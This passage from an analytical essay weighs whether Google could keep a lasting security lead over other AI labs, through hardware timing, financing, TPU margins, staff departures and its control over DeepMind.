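The dates are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. The labs would have time to catch up if the rule were announced well in advance, but an emergency rule would help companies that already met it. Google could use its exclusive period to rent the labs space in its SL4 buildings rather than shut them out, which would make security a direct cause of their dependence on a competitor.

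Google does not publicly seek a lasting security advantage. It says its security recommendations will work only if the entire field applies them, and a company trying to profit from better security would have little reason to want that. But a rule that applied equally to everyone could still favor Google if Google complied first.

### How long a lead could last

A security gap between two rich companies can last for years. Google began rebuilding its login system after the 2009 attacks, and Microsoft still lacked comparable protections in 2023. The attackers may have been the same people, since security companies link Storm-0558, the group that breached Microsoft in 2023, to Operation Aurora, the 2009 campaign that hit Google. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that at least one major cloud company already used each of the technical protections it recommended. Microsoft could have afforded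 them too, but the board found that its corporate culture gave security too low a priority.

That gap of about 14 years lasted partly because Microsoft could keep growing without closing it. If customers or governments started choosing suppliers by their security, companies that were behind would have a much stronger reason to catch up. A security lead is therefore most likely to last when buyers give it little weight. A valuable lead would last only if rivals couldn't catch up even when they wanted to.

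A lasting advantage is most likely in hardware. A lab that asks for a new security feature today may wait two or three years for the chip, and Google could use that time to design the next feature. If Google did this with every generation, it would stay ahead even though each feature eventually reached everyone. How much that lead mattered would depend on whether the newest feature stopped attacks that the previous generation could not.

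Shared standards make it easier to catch up on the rest. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the SL5 draft as a set of additions to NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalog of security measures that many organizations follow. A lab that uses the catalog can see what it would have to add without first inventing its own version of SL5.

Some of the expertise has already left Google. Thiergart and colleagues thank former security chiefs of Google Cloud and Google DeepMind, a former Google vice president of security engineering, and an Anthropic employee who used to work at Google. In August 2026 Google also announced that Jeff Dean, who started the TPU program, was leaving, according to Kan and colleagues. Experienced people can bring good methods to a new employer in weeks, but they still have to persuade that employer to pay for the methods.

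### Cash and cheaper chips

Google's financial advantages are more certain. In March 2026, Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* reported that Google was relying less on debt to pay for its AI expansion than any other hyperscaler. OpenAI was projecting a loss of $14 billion for the year. Google can start construction without first getting a loan, while a lab may need a larger company to guarantee its rent.

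Google also avoids paying another company a profit on its chips. If it earns an operating margin of about 30% on TPU systems at $35 billion per gigawatt, as Kan and colleagues suggest, the buyer pays about $10.5 billion per gigawatt more than the systems cost Google. Google could spend that difference on security measures such as shielded rooms. But when chips are scarce, the saving is smaller, because every system that Google keeps for Gemini is one it cannot sell. Kan and colleagues describe Gemini's developers and the cloud business competing for the same chips.

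Wealth improves a company's security only if the company chooses to spend it on security. Microsoft was one of the world's richest companies when it left a seven-year-old key active. A lab that raised enough capital could pay for many of the same protections as Google, so Google's wealth gives it a head start in security but not a permanent advantage.

Ownership also has a disadvantage for the people who develop the models, because they cannot take their work elsewhere. Axios, citing a biography of Demis Hassabis, reports that he and Mustafa Suleyman, both co-founders of DeepMind, tried to make the company independent of Google again. Lawyers and bankers worked on the plan for three years, but Google did not let DeepMind leave. If Google's security turned out to be worse than Amazon's, Anthropic could move its most sensitive model to Amazon, but DeepMind would need Google's permission.
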